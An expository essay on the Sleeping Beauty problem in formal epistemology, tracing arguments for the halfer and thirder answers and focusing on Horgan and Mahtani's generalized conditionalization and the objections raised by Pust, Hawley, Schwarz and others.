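# Horgan and Mahtani's generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem

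## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the standard rule for changing beliefs

Sleeping Beauty is the subject of an imaginary experiment with a coin and a memory-erasing drug. In *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan and Mahtani (2013) gave a new argument that, on waking, she should assign probability 1/3 to the coin having landed heads. Their argument depends on generalized conditionalization, a rule for revising probabilities that lets a person update from probabilities she never previously held. They claimed that two objections Joel Pust raised in 2008 against other arguments for the same answer do not apply to theirs.

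### The experiment

On Sunday some researchers put Beauty to sleep. They will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her briefly on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her what day it is. A Tuesday waking feels exactly like a Monday one, and in both the last thing she remembers is Sunday evening. Beauty knows all of this before she goes to sleep, and she reasons faultlessly. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

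Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention. Robert Stalnaker, who had come across similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, had already named it. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had discussed a version in 1997 without choosing between the two obvious answers. Elga points out that the drug need not exist, as long as Beauty believes the set-up is as described.

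The quick case for 1/2 is that the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake up. The quick case for 1/3 is based on counting wakings. Winkler notes in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* that in a hundred runs of the experiment, Beauty wakes about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings follow heads. Those who answer 1/2 (halfers) reply that one should count tosses. Betting does not settle the question. Winkler describes a bet, offered at every waking, that costs Beauty $3 if the coin landed heads and pays her $2 if it landed tails. Someone whose probability for heads is 1/3 (a thirder) expects to gain from the bet, while a halfer expects to lose. Over the whole experiment, taking the bet at every waking is favorable, because Beauty gains $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads. But she gains $4 only because she bets twice on tails, so a halfer can say that the extra waking changes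 the stakes but not the probability of heads.

Two outcomes and two days make four cells:

- H1: heads, and today is Monday
- H2: heads, and today is Tuesday
- T1: tails, and today is Monday
- T2: tails, and today is Tuesday

Beauty is asleep in H2, so she can rule it out when she finds herself awake, and Elga's own argument uses only the other three possibilities. Much of the later dispute is about whether H2 ever had a probability for her to take away.

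### Conditionalization

Philosophers who work on questions of this kind measure confidence by credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Most of them accept two basic norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. At any one time, a person's credences should obey the laws of probability, so that her credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add up to 1. And when she learns something, she should change her credences by conditionalization. If E is everything she has just learned, her new credence in any statement A should equal her old credence in A given E:

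Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(A | E) = Cr_old(A and E) / Cr_old(E), provided that Cr_old(E) is not 0.

Suppose that an office worker wonders one morning whether a colleague, who sometimes drives to work and sometimes cycles, is at home ill. The worker's credences are 0.1 that the colleague is ill and has left the car at home, 0.3 that the colleague is well and has cycled, and 0.6 that the colleague is well and has driven. Then the worker sees that the car is not in the car park. The worker's credence in the third possibility drops to 0. The other two credences add up to only 0.4, so the worker divides each by 0.4, which gives 0.25 for illness and 0.75 for cycling. Illness has become more probable, but cycling is still three times as probable as illness, because the car would be missing from the car park in either case.

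Under the formula, a credence of 1 or 0 never changes, whatever the person learns later. Conditionalizing on something she was already certain of leaves all her credences unchanged.

### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga's argument has two steps, each of which imagines that Beauty, just after waking, receives a further piece of news.

In the first, somebody tells her that the coin landed tails, so she knows that she is in T1 or T2. The two feel the same to her and belong to the same history of the world, with the same coin toss, drug and wakings. They differ only in her position in that history. Elga held that even a very restricted principle of indifference, one that spreads credence evenly only over situations as alike as these, requires her to think them equally likely. So Cr(T1 | T1 or T2) = 1/2, and therefore Cr(T1) = Cr(T2).

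In the second step, Elga observes that the researchers need the result of the toss only when they decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday. They could toss the coin before or after the Monday waking, and her credence in heads should be the same either way. Suppose they toss it on Monday night, and Beauty knows this. If somebody tells her when she wakes that it is Monday, she knows that she is in H1 or T1. Her credence in H1 is then her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which should be 1/2. So Cr(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore Cr(H1) = Cr(T1).

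All three cells are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3. Heads is true in only one of them.

Both steps use conditionalization within a single waking. They assume that what Beauty would believe after the news equals what she now believes conditional on it. Elga accepts the rule there, but his conclusion violates it between Sunday and Monday, when Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although, on Elga's account, she has received no new information. By that he means evidence that rules out some way the whole world might have been. Waking up rules out none, because Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake on Monday.

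According to Elga, the change is that Beauty's place in time is now relevant to how the coin landed. Given that it is Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2; given that it is Tuesday and she is awake, it is 0. Her overall credence is a weighted average of the two. With credence 2/3 in Monday and 1/3 in Tuesday, the average is 1/3. The averaging alone shows that her credence in heads must be below 1/2 if she grants heads 1/2 on Monday and gives some credence to its being Tuesday. The exact figure depends on treating T1 and T2 as equally likely.

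The conclusion also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle. Under this principle, a person who is certain she will have a particular credence tomorrow, and who expects no new information or mental mishap before then, should have that credence now. On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will give heads a credence of 1/3 on Monday, but nobody thinks she should do so on Sunday. Halfers count this against the thirder, whereas Elga took it as a counterexample to Reflection. Winkler argues that something similar happens without drugs. In Fred's town, a siren sounds at 7:00 if snow has closed the school. Fred wakes much earlier, without a clock, and gives a closure a credence of 1/2. As he continues to hear nothing, his credence falls, perhaps to 1/3 by 6:59. He can foresee this when he wakes, but has no reason to lower his credence then. The example weakens the appeal to Reflection, but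 Fred's credence falls because he has heard no siren, and Elga's Beauty has no such evidence.

### Lewis's reply and the kinds of halfer

In his 2001 reply to Elga, David Lewis agreed that Beauty should give T1 and T2 equal credence. But he started from a premise that Elga had given up, that only new evidence relevant to the coin can change a credence about the coin. As Ackermans (2026) explains in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Lewis applied this premise to Beauty's evidence on waking, which amounts to "H1 or T1 or T2". He denied that this evidence bears on how the coin landed, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, as it was on Sunday. H1 therefore gets a credence of 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each.

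If she then learns that it is Monday, she conditionalizes in the ordinary way. She rules out T2. H1 and T1 had a combined probability of 3/4, so her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

Most critics have objected to what Lewis's view implies once Beauty learns that it is Monday. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she is then twice as confident of heads as of tails, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Winkler calls this a hard position to maintain, and Ackermans reports that many find it implausible though coherent. Elga's view relies on the same arithmetic. Learning that it is Monday rules out a tails possibility and no heads possibility that was still open, so Beauty's confidence in heads must rise, from 1/3 to 1/2 on Elga's view and from 1/2 to 2/3 on Lewis's. Elga and Lewis disagree about whether her confidence should match the coin's known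 chance before she learns the day or after.

Double halfers, including Bostrom (2007) in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, answer 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. They must then explain why she does not reach 2/3 by conditionalizing on what she learns. Bostrom argues that his model only appears to violate conditionalization.

| Credence in heads | On Sunday | On waking | On learning that it is Monday |
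|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Winkler has a more everyday version that shows a drawback of the position in the last row. A new sleeping pill works for half of those who take it. The other half wake once in the night, fall asleep again, and don't remember it in the morning. Charlie, who has taken the pill, wakes behind blackout shades and cannot tell whether it is night or morning. A thirder's credence that the pill worked is 1/3. If Charlie raises the shades and sees darkness, the pill has failed, and everyone agrees that his credence drops to 0. If he sees the sun, the thirder moves up to 1/2, and a Lewisian halfer moves from 1/2 to 2/3. A double halfer stays at 1/2, so looking out of the window can lower Charlie's credence but never raise it.

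Ackermans reports that most published positions are thirder, and Winkler had already judged the thirder view dominant. Winkler also warns against measuring support by counting papers, since many were written to attack the leading position.

### Why self-locating belief troubles the rule

Beauty's uncertainty about the day is uncertainty about her own position, and philosophers have treated beliefs about one's own position as a separate topic since the late 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with an example from John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only then did he come to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argued that this new belief is essentially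 indexical, meaning that no description without a word like "I" captures it. "Today is Monday" is self-locating in the same way, because someone could know the complete history of the world, dates included, and still not know which date is today.

Conditionalization suits questions whose answers stay the same while evidence comes in, such as what the atomic number of lead is, but the truth of "It is now noon" changes with time. In the encyclopedia's example, a professor is certain at 11:30 that it is not noon. Half an hour later the professor should be certain that it is, but conditionalization can neither lower the old certainty nor raise the new belief from 0.

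Beauty is in the professor's position. On Sunday she is certain that today is Sunday, so her credence in "today is Monday" is 0. To conditionalize her Sunday credences directly on it, she would have to divide her credence in "heads and today is Monday", which is also 0, by 0, so the conditional credence is undefined. Milano acknowledges in *Bayesian Beauty* that this is a natural objection to any attempt to treat the problem by the standard rule. Replacing the indexical with a date does not help. "I am awake at some time on Monday" means the same on every day of the week, but Beauty was already certain of it on Sunday, so conditionalizing on it leaves her credence in heads at 1/2, which is the halfer's answer.

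In ordinary life the gap is easy to fill. Someone who goes to bed on Sunday and wakes on Monday shifts every belief about "today" by one day. Several philosophers have built formal rules around such a shift. In Namjoong Kim's version, a person's credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday should match her credence on Wednesday that it was raining that day. Beauty cannot do this because she does not know how far to shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the standard rule needs some amendment or supplement, but much disagreement about which. Among the dissenters, Bradley (2011) argues in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* that in an important range of cases, acquiring a belief about the time should not affect beliefs whose truth does not change with time, and he defends this against the supposed counterexample of Sleeping Beauty.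 Several amendments share the name "generalized conditionalization". The encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology uses it for one rule that deals with newly invented theories and another that deals with lost certainties, and neither is Horgan and Mahtani's.

A thirder who thinks a change of credence requires new evidence has to find something that Beauty learns. Elga declined to look for it. Others, including Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, have argued for 1/3 by treating her being awake now as evidence. Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, says the evidence is that she is awakened today. Winkler supports the idea with an example in which a display in the bedroom counts the days since the asteroid impact at Chicxulub. Beauty wakes and reads an eleven-digit number. She can't work out the day of the week from it, but she now knows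 that she is awake on that numbered day, and she did not know beforehand that she would be. Winkler concedes that in some formal treatments any such clock changes the answer to the problem, so a halfer can accept the example but deny that it applies to a room without a clock.

Even if being awake today is evidence, it can count against heads only by ruling out H2, which must first have had some probability. On Sunday Beauty gave H2 none, because she knew that it was Sunday. By the time she has lost track of the day, she is awake and H2 is already ruled out. If her credence in heads does change, we therefore need to explain what she has learned and which earlier probabilities she updates from.

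## Horgan's first argument and Pust's objection, 2004 to 2008

Horgan offered an answer to both questions in the journal *Analysis* in 2004 and restated it three years later. On his account, Beauty learns "I am awakened today by the experimenters". She works out the starting probabilities after she wakes, instead of updating from her Sunday credences. To do this, she asks how probable each of the four cells is given the rest of what she knows.

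### Horgan's calculation

Beauty first brackets some of her information, which means setting it aside to see what the rest supports. She brackets the fact that the experimenters woke her today and the fact that she is awake now, since the second fact alone would exclude H2. She keeps what she knows about the experiment and the information that today is either Monday or Tuesday.

H2 is consistent with the remaining information. Horgan gives each of the four cells a preliminary probability of 1/4, meaning its probability relative to that information. Beauty then conditionalizes on the statement she bracketed.

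| Cell | Preliminary probability | Probability that the cell is true and she is awakened today | Probability after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| H2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The third column adds up to 3/4, and dividing each entry by 3/4 gives the last column. The probability of heads starts at 1/2, split between H1 and H2, and ends at 1/3.

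Horgan calls this synchronic updating, because the starting and finishing probabilities belong to the same moment. Ordinary conditionalization is diachronic, because it starts from earlier credences. Horgan regards it as a special case of the same procedure. Someone who has just learned E also updates from probabilities relative to part of what she now knows, namely everything except E. In the ordinary case, that part is all the relevant information she had at some earlier time. There was no such time for Beauty, because she lost track of the day only by waking up.

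Dorr and Arntzenius had already reached the same figures by changing the story. As White (2006) presents their argument in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, the experimenters also wake Beauty on Tuesday after heads, but shortly afterwards she has an experience that shows her she is in H2. For a short while after waking, she actually holds a credence of 1/4 in each of the four cells. When the experience fails to come, she rules out H2 and gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3. A critic can reply that the altered story differs from the original in some way that matters. Horgan's argument avoids this reply by keeping the original story, but it depends on probabilities that Beauty never held as credences.

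Unlike Elga, Horgan attributes the whole change in Beauty's credence to new information. Ruth Weintraub, also writing in 2004, agrees with Horgan about what that information is.

### White's adjustable waking device

White tests the arguments for 1/3 on a more general version of the experiment. Each time the experimenters would have woken Beauty in the original, they instead switch on a device that wakes her with chance c, where c is above 0 and at most 1. If c is 1, this is the original problem. If c is less than 1, Beauty may sleep through the whole experiment, so even a halfer must agree that by waking she learns that she is awake at least once. This is evidence for tails, because the device has two opportunities to wake her after tails and only one after heads.

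The probability of at least one waking is c after heads and 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², after tails. Conditionalizing her Sunday credences on "I am awake at least once" therefore gives:

Cr(heads | awake at least once) = (c/2) / (c/2 + (2c − c²)/2) = 1/(3 − c)

If c is 1/2, the answer is 2/5. It rises to 1/2 as c approaches 1 and falls towards 1/3 as c approaches 0.

Horgan's method gives 1/3 whatever c is. The preliminary probability that Beauty is in a given cell and the device wakes her today is c/4 for H1, T1 and T2, and 0 for H2. These sum to 3c/4, and c/4 divided by 3c/4 is 1/3. White shows that Elga's argument and the one by Dorr and Arntzenius also give 1/3 for every value of c.

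White considers this unacceptable. At least one waking is 2 − c times as probable after tails as after heads, so the evidence is stronger when c is small, and Beauty's credence in heads ought to reflect that. He sharpens the complaint with a case in which c is 0.1 and, after tails, the experimenters switch on the device once a day for twenty-five days. The probability that Beauty wakes at least once is then about 0.93 after tails and only 0.1 after heads. Yet on the thirder's reasoning her credence in heads is the same as it would be if c were 1 and she were certain to wake either way. (Extending Horgan's calculation to this case gives 1/26 for both values of c.)

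Horgan accepts White's figures for "awake at least once" but argues that Beauty learns something stronger, that she is awakened today. This entails that she is awakened at least once, but the reverse does not hold. A person should conditionalize on the strongest thing she has learned, so Beauty should conditionalize on being awakened today. A less reliable device lowers the probability of being awakened today by the same factor in H1, T1 and T2, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Horgan thinks White's objection is a problem for Elga, who cannot give this answer because he agrees with White that Beauty learns nothing relevant in the original problem.

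The reply is consistent, but it will not persuade a halfer who denies that "today" adds anything relevant to the coin. In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr argues against halfers without relying on that word. He applies their own rule to wakings that can differ in character. Suppose a waking can be any of n equally likely kinds, each with a different sound outside the room. When Beauty hears one of the sounds, she learns that she hears it during at least one waking. The probability of this is 1/n after heads and 1 − ((n − 1)/n)² after tails, so her credence in heads should be n/(3n − 1). This is White's formula with c equal to 1/n. For ten possible sounds it gives 10/29, or about 0.34. Dorr concludes that the answer is very near 1/3 in any realistic version of the experiment. A halfer can keep exactly 1/2 by stipulating that Beauty knows in advance what her wakings will be like in every respect,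 but the answer then holds only for that idealized case.

### Pust's objection

Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, credits Horgan with the clearest account of why Beauty has evidence against heads, but argues that the account neglects facts about epistemic probability, the probability of a statement relative to a body of evidence. Horgan and Mahtani later counted two attacks in Pust's paper. The exchange that followed it centred on an argument that H2 has a preliminary probability of 0, not 1/4. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, reproduces it in seven steps, which amount to the following:

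1. The epistemic probability of a statement is how strongly an agent ought to believe it in some epistemic situation that is logically possible.
2. In every such situation, the agent ought to be certain of "I am conscious now".
3. So Beauty's preliminary probability for "I am conscious now" is 1 (from 1 and 2).
4. Her preliminary probability is also 1 for the statement that she is conscious now only if the experimenters have awakened her today.
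5. So her preliminary probability for having been awakened today is 1 (from 3 and 4).
6. Given that she has been awakened today, the probability of H2 is 0.
7. So the preliminary probability of H2 is 0 (from 5 and 6).

If Pust's argument succeeds, Beauty has nothing to update on, because her preliminary probability for having been awakened today is already 1. This would undermine Horgan's explanation of why her probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but it would not prove that halfers are right. If heads keeps its preliminary probability of 1/2, H1 gets all of it, which is the halfer's answer. Someone persuaded by Elga could instead give H1, T1 and T2 a probability of 1/3 each from the start.

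Steps 3, 5 and 7 are only conclusions. Steps 4 and 6 follow from the rules of the experiment, though step 4 also requires that Beauty sleep without dreaming unless the experimenters wake her. (Ackermans makes step 4 false by giving her lucid dreams, which changes the story.) Step 2 is hard to deny, because anybody who considers whether she is conscious is conscious. The argument therefore depends on step 1. If a probability must be what some possible person ought to believe, Beauty cannot set aside her own consciousness, because every possible person in her place would be certain of being conscious. Without step 1, she can set it aside like other facts.

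### Evidential support and rational credence

In *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan rejected step 1, replying that it is irrelevant whether anybody could be in an epistemic situation in which H2 is true. He took 1/4 to measure how strongly one part of Beauty's information supports H2. That part is what she knew on Sunday plus the information that today is Monday or Tuesday. It is consistent with all four cells and, Horgan maintained, supports them equally, even though she would be unconscious if H2 were true.

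People do assess support in this way. A juror who has heard a confession can still ask, without forgetting it, how strongly the fingerprints alone point to the defendant. In that case, somebody else could have known only about the fingerprints. Pust's objection applies to cases where nobody could have only the corresponding part of the evidence.

A closer comparison is a patient who wakes up during an operation. Suppose the anaesthetic leaves one patient in a thousand awake at any given moment. The patient can sensibly think that, given only how the drug works, it was very improbable that she would be awake now, even though nobody could ever have had a credence of one in a thousand in "I am awake now". This suggests that step 1 is too strict as a definition of probability. A defender of step 1 could say that the figure applies to another statement, such as "this patient is awake at 10:40",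 which a surgeon can believe to any degree. No such substitute works for Beauty, because she was certain all along that she would be awake on Monday, and she does not know which day "today" is.

Even if H2 has a degree of support of 1/4, Horgan still has to explain why that should affect what Beauty believes. In *Synthese* in 2013, Pust argued that support must be understood in a way that plausibly constrains rational credence, and that the most plausible such account conflicts with essential parts of Horgan's argument. He claimed that the conflict arises on each of the three main theories of the content of thoughts expressed with words like "now" and "I". So Pust no longer needed step 1 as a definition, because he could grant that support and credence are different and ask what connects them.

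Horgan continued the exchange in 2017 in *Essays on Paradoxes*, a collection that also contains a new essay on epistemic probability. He holds there that Sleeping Beauty calls for preliminary probabilities that are not prior probabilities. He also holds, on the basis of a different puzzle about two envelopes of money, that some things that could not have been true have an epistemic probability above 0. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi might reasonably give a probability of 1/10 to a false statement about it. Pust raised a different difficulty, which is that nobody in Beauty's place could be wondering about H2 at the time, although H2 could well be true. The pi example satisfies step 1, because a person can easily be ignorant of a digit of pi.

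### Hawley and Schwarz on what Beauty learns

Other critics accepted Horgan's two-stage method for the sake of argument and attacked his choice of what to bracket. Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, adds a ballet poster to the story. On Sunday Beauty sees it hanging on the outside of her door. It stays there if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, somebody removes it at midnight on Monday, while she is asleep, and puts it back twenty-four hours later. She knows all this, but she can't see the poster from her bed.

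The poster is on the door whenever Beauty is awake during the experiment, and Hawley says Beauty remains certain of this from Sunday onwards. In H2 the poster would be missing, so information she already had on Sunday rules out H2. The preliminary probability of H2 is therefore 0, and learning that she has been awakened has no effect. Yet a poster she cannot see should make no difference to her credence about the coin. Hawley adds that Horgan's grounds for bracketing Beauty's consciousness do not apply to the poster. She had the information about the poster on Sunday, and it does not entail that she has been awakened, because the poster is also there on Monday before she wakes.

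Horgan has a better answer than Hawley allows. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that the poster is on the door that day. Once she no longer knows what day it is, she can be certain that the poster is there now only because she is awake now and the poster is there whenever she is awake. If she brackets being awake, she loses that reason. Hawley considers the reply that "the poster is on the door" conveys different information on different days, and answers that Beauty is certain of the sentence throughout. But her reasons for being certain of it can differ between the two days.

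Hawley's own position would give Beauty another reason, because he thinks she should be certain it is Monday whenever she wakes. He argues from the premises that her credence in heads on waking is 1/2 and that her credence in heads given that it is Monday is also 1/2. Since heads is possible only if it is Monday, the second credence equals the first divided by her credence that it is Monday, which must therefore be 1. Hawley thus gets the double halfer's figures without departing from conditionalization. But if the coin lands tails, Beauty is certain of something false on Tuesday. Hawley accepts this because he finds it harder to believe that she learns anything about the coin by waking.

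Wolfgang Schwarz, who had defended 1/2 at a workshop with Horgan in 2008, argues in *Terry Horgan on Sleeping Beauty* that Horgan left out some of Beauty's evidence, namely her memory of what she believed on Sunday. A rational person should ordinarily trust her earlier self about what follows from the next thing she learns. On Sunday Beauty was certain that she would next learn that she had woken up in just this way, and her credence in heads given that was 1/2. So it should still be 1/2. The argument requires her to regard her present state as coming directly after Sunday's, even if today is Tuesday and the drug has erased her memory of Monday. Schwarz thinks many versions of the story allow this, including the original.

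Schwarz's second objection is to the preliminary probabilities. He says Horgan in effect has Beauty start again as if she had forgotten everything she ever learned, when she could carry her Sunday credences forward and adjust them. He admits that a rule of this kind can require a person to stick to an earlier credence even when she has no direct evidence of what it was.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwarz that their disagreement here depends on which of two questions they are asking. The first is how confident Beauty should be in heads if she sensibly updates her earlier beliefs, and Schwarz answers 1/2. The second is what probability an ideal agent would give to heads on Monday's evidence alone. Schwarz concedes that this may be 1/3, at least in versions of the story where Beauty cannot treat her present state as coming directly after Sunday's. Horgan's figures for evidential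 support are answers to the second question. To derive Beauty's credence from them, he needs a reason for her to follow Monday's evidence even where it departs from what she believed on Sunday.

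## The 2013 rule, Pust's reply and Horgan's defence

Horgan's first argument treated Beauty's waking as new evidence, which Beauty could use only by setting aside the fact that she was awake. Horgan and Mahtani's argument in *Erkenntnis* relies instead on information Beauty already had. They call the procedure "synchronic conditionalization on old information" and present it as a case of a more general rule, generalized conditionalization, which they defend as legitimate in its own right.

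### The rule

In symbols, the rule is:

P(A) = P_pre(A | B) = P_pre(A and B) / P_pre(B), provided that P_pre(B) is not 0.

B is the information a person brackets. P_pre(A) is the preliminary probability of A given only the rest of what she knows. P(A) is the probability of A given everything she knows, which is her recommended credence under the rule.

Ordinary conditionalization is the case in which the person has just learned B and the preliminary probabilities are her credences before learning it. In the earlier example, the office worker wondered about an absent colleague and then saw that the colleague's car was missing. Suppose instead that the worker notices the empty parking space first and only then wonders where the colleague is. It would be odd if this change of order affected the answer. The worker has no earlier credences to update, but can still ask how probable illness, cycling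 and driving are apart from the missing car, arrive at the same starting figures, and conditionalize to reach the same 0.25 for illness.

Horgan (2015), in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, names two ways the rule goes beyond the ordinary one. One concerns possibilities about the present time. On Sunday Beauty gave all four cells a credence of 0, which the ordinary rule can never raise. Horgan allows her to use them because they are possibilities for her when she wakes. People reason this way after a nap. For example, a man who wakes to the sound of a church clock has to judge whether it is now three or four, although before he fell asleep he was certain that it was neither.

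The other departure is that a person can bracket old evidence and then conditionalize on it. Under the ordinary rule, old evidence has no effect, which philosophers of science have long considered a problem. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity gives the right figure, physicists counted the shift as strong evidence for his theory, although they had learned nothing new about Mercury. A natural way to explain this is to ask how probable the theory would be without the information about Mercury, and how much that information raises its probability.

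### A reconstruction of the argument for 1/3

The phrase "old information" could cover several things Beauty knows. In the reconstruction below, it means the rule that she sleeps through Tuesday after heads, because this reading gives an argument with the features Horgan and Mahtani claim for theirs. They may have divided up her information differently.

1. Beauty keeps the information that she is awake now, that today is Monday or Tuesday, and that the researchers are using a fair coin.
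2. She brackets the rule that, after heads, the researchers let her sleep through Tuesday.
3. Without that rule, she has no reason to favour any of the four cells, so each has a preliminary probability of 1/4.
4. She conditionalizes on the rule. Since she is awake, it excludes H2 and leaves H1, T1 and T2 with 1/3 each.

The answer of 1/3 requires only that H1, T1 and T2 start with equal probabilities. A critic might say that in step 3 she should give H2 less than 1/4, since for all she knows the researchers might have let her sleep in that cell. But if H2 starts at 1/10 and the other three at 3/10 each, removing H2 still leaves them with 1/3 each.

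| | Horgan's first argument | The 2013 argument, as reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| What Beauty brackets | That she is awake and the experimenters woke her today | That she sleeps through Tuesday after heads |
| What she keeps | The rules of the experiment | That she is awake now |
| Why H2 is possible at the start | She might be asleep | The researchers might wake her on Tuesday after heads |
| Probability of heads, before and after | 1/2, then 1/3 | 1/2, then 1/3 |

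In 2008 Pust had argued that because Beauty is certain she is conscious, her preliminary probability for H2 is 0. That argument also relies on the rule about Tuesday. If Beauty brackets that rule, she can be certain that she is conscious and still think that today might be Tuesday and the coin might have landed heads.

The reconstruction even satisfies the definition of probability behind Pust's objection, on which a probability must be a degree of belief that some possible person ought to have. Nobody could be conscious without having the information that she is conscious, but somebody could wake up without knowing the rule about Tuesday, for example if the researchers forgot to mention it.

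Hawley's ballet poster, which hangs on Beauty's door whenever she is awake, is not a problem either. She is certain that the poster is there now only because she knows that she would be asleep on Tuesday after heads. When she brackets the rule about Tuesday, she loses her reason for being certain.

### Does it matter when she learned the rule?

Beauty has known the rule about Tuesday since Sunday, whereas the imaginary person would learn it only after waking. If that person ends up with credence 1/3, we still need an argument that Beauty should too. Russell (2020) addresses this in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence* with an argument of the same form.

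Russell imagines a woman who wakes up with no idea where she is or what day it is. She notices that she woke up today, and she finds three index cards she knows are trustworthy. She reads on the first card that it is Monday or Tuesday, and on the second that somebody has flipped a fair coin. At this point her evidence supports each of the four cells to degree 1/4. She then reads on the third that she does not wake up on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. This rules out H2 without giving her any information about the other cells, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3.

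To apply this to Beauty, Russell uses a principle he calls Combined Evidence. If P_E(H) is the degree to which evidence E supports H, then:

P_E1&E2(H) = P_E1(H | E2), provided that P_E1(E2) is not 0.

If E1 is the information that Beauty keeps and E2 is the information that she brackets, this formula is the same as Horgan and Mahtani's. It does not refer to earlier and later times. Russell has the woman read the cards one by one only to make the conditional probabilities vivid. On waking, Beauty has all the information that the woman has after the third card, and that information supports heads to degree 1/3 regardless of how Beauty acquired it.

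The principle also explains why Horgan's two arguments agree. They divide the same total information in different places, and if all the degrees of support come from one consistent set of probabilities, where they divide it cannot affect the result. Russell calls such a set an ur-prior, a single probability function that encodes how strongly any evidence supports any statement. Many philosophers, including Frank Ramsey, have doubted that one exists. Russell is inclined to allow different functions for different people or times. It may make no sense to ask what somebody should believe on no evidence, not even that she exists, but he points out that the argument only needs support relations for ordinary bodies of evidence, such as what the woman knows after two cards.

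Russell, unusually, attributes the starting figure of 1/4 to a convention of puzzles rather than to Elga's principle of indifference or any other requirement of rationality. When a story has a goat behind one of three doors, the audience understands that each door is equally likely to hide it and that the goat's position does not depend on which door the contestant opens. The same convention gives the woman with the cards equal probabilities for the four cells. He thereby avoids the well-known difficulties of general indifference principles, but he adds that outside puzzles one would have to check whether equal and independent probabilities are appropriate.

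He also answers a complaint that applies to any argument in which Beauty's waking counts against heads. Waking can give her evidence against heads, but she can never get the opposite evidence, because she would have to notice that she was asleep. If she can predict on Sunday that her confidence in heads will fall, why not lower it at once? Russell compares her with someone who would like to know that he is popular but would rather not find out that he isn't. He asks a friend to wake him tonight only if he is popular. If he wakes, he has evidence that he is popular, and he runs no risk of noticing in his sleep that nobody woke him. (In the morning he will realise that nobody did.)

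No theorem of probability is violated here. If the things a person might learn cover every case, her credence in H is a weighted average of her credences in H given each of them, so if one would lower her credence, another must raise it. This doesn't apply to Beauty, because the things she might learn leave out H2, when she is asleep and learns nothing. It does apply to a bystander who stays awake on both days without knowing which is which. Seeing Beauty awake lowers the bystander's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, while seeing her asleep would raise it to 1. Russell argues that Beauty, when awake, has access to the same fact as the bystander, and that it supports the same conclusion.

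The imbalance disappears in the reconstructed 2013 argument. Someone who reads the rule after waking might instead have read the opposite rule, under which she sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands tails. The same reasoning would then have raised her credence in heads to 2/3.

### Pust's reply and Horgan's elaborations

Pust raised several objections to Horgan and Mahtani in his 2014 paper *Beauty and generalized conditionalization*. Ackermans groups this paper with Pust's 2008 and 2013 papers as objections to the synchronic updating in Horgan's arguments. Horgan responded to the 2014 paper in a 2015 paper of his own. He maintains that the objections do not undermine the argument, but concedes that the argument needs several further elaborations, which he considers plausible independently of the dispute.

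The argument needs elaborating because the formula does not determine where preliminary probabilities come from. Ordinarily they are the person's earlier credences, but Beauty's Sunday credences in the four cells were all 0, so they cannot serve as preliminary probabilities. A thirder who gives each cell a preliminary probability of 1/4 is making a claim about what Beauty's remaining information supports, and a halfer can accept the rule but reject that claim.

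The example of the woman with the cards makes the claim easier to accept because she actually holds a credence of 1/4 in each cell before she reads the third card. But it does not show that Beauty must treat herself as if she were that woman. Beauty also remembers Sunday, when her credence in heads was 1/2 and she already knew the rule. Schwarz had argued, against Horgan's earlier version, that this memory is itself evidence. If he is right, Beauty and the woman have different total information, and Combined Evidence gives no reason to expect the same answer for both.

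Russell allows for a difference of this kind, but in Beauty's evidence. On some theories of evidence, a person's evidence includes the facts she remembers as well as how things seem to her. On Monday, nobody has yet interfered with Beauty's memory, so perhaps she really remembers that yesterday was Sunday. If so, her evidence entails that today is Monday. Conditionalizing on that rules out T2 and raises the probability of heads from 1/3 back to 1/2. On Tuesday, the drug has taken effect and she only seems to remember that yesterday was Sunday, so the probability of heads stays at 1/3.

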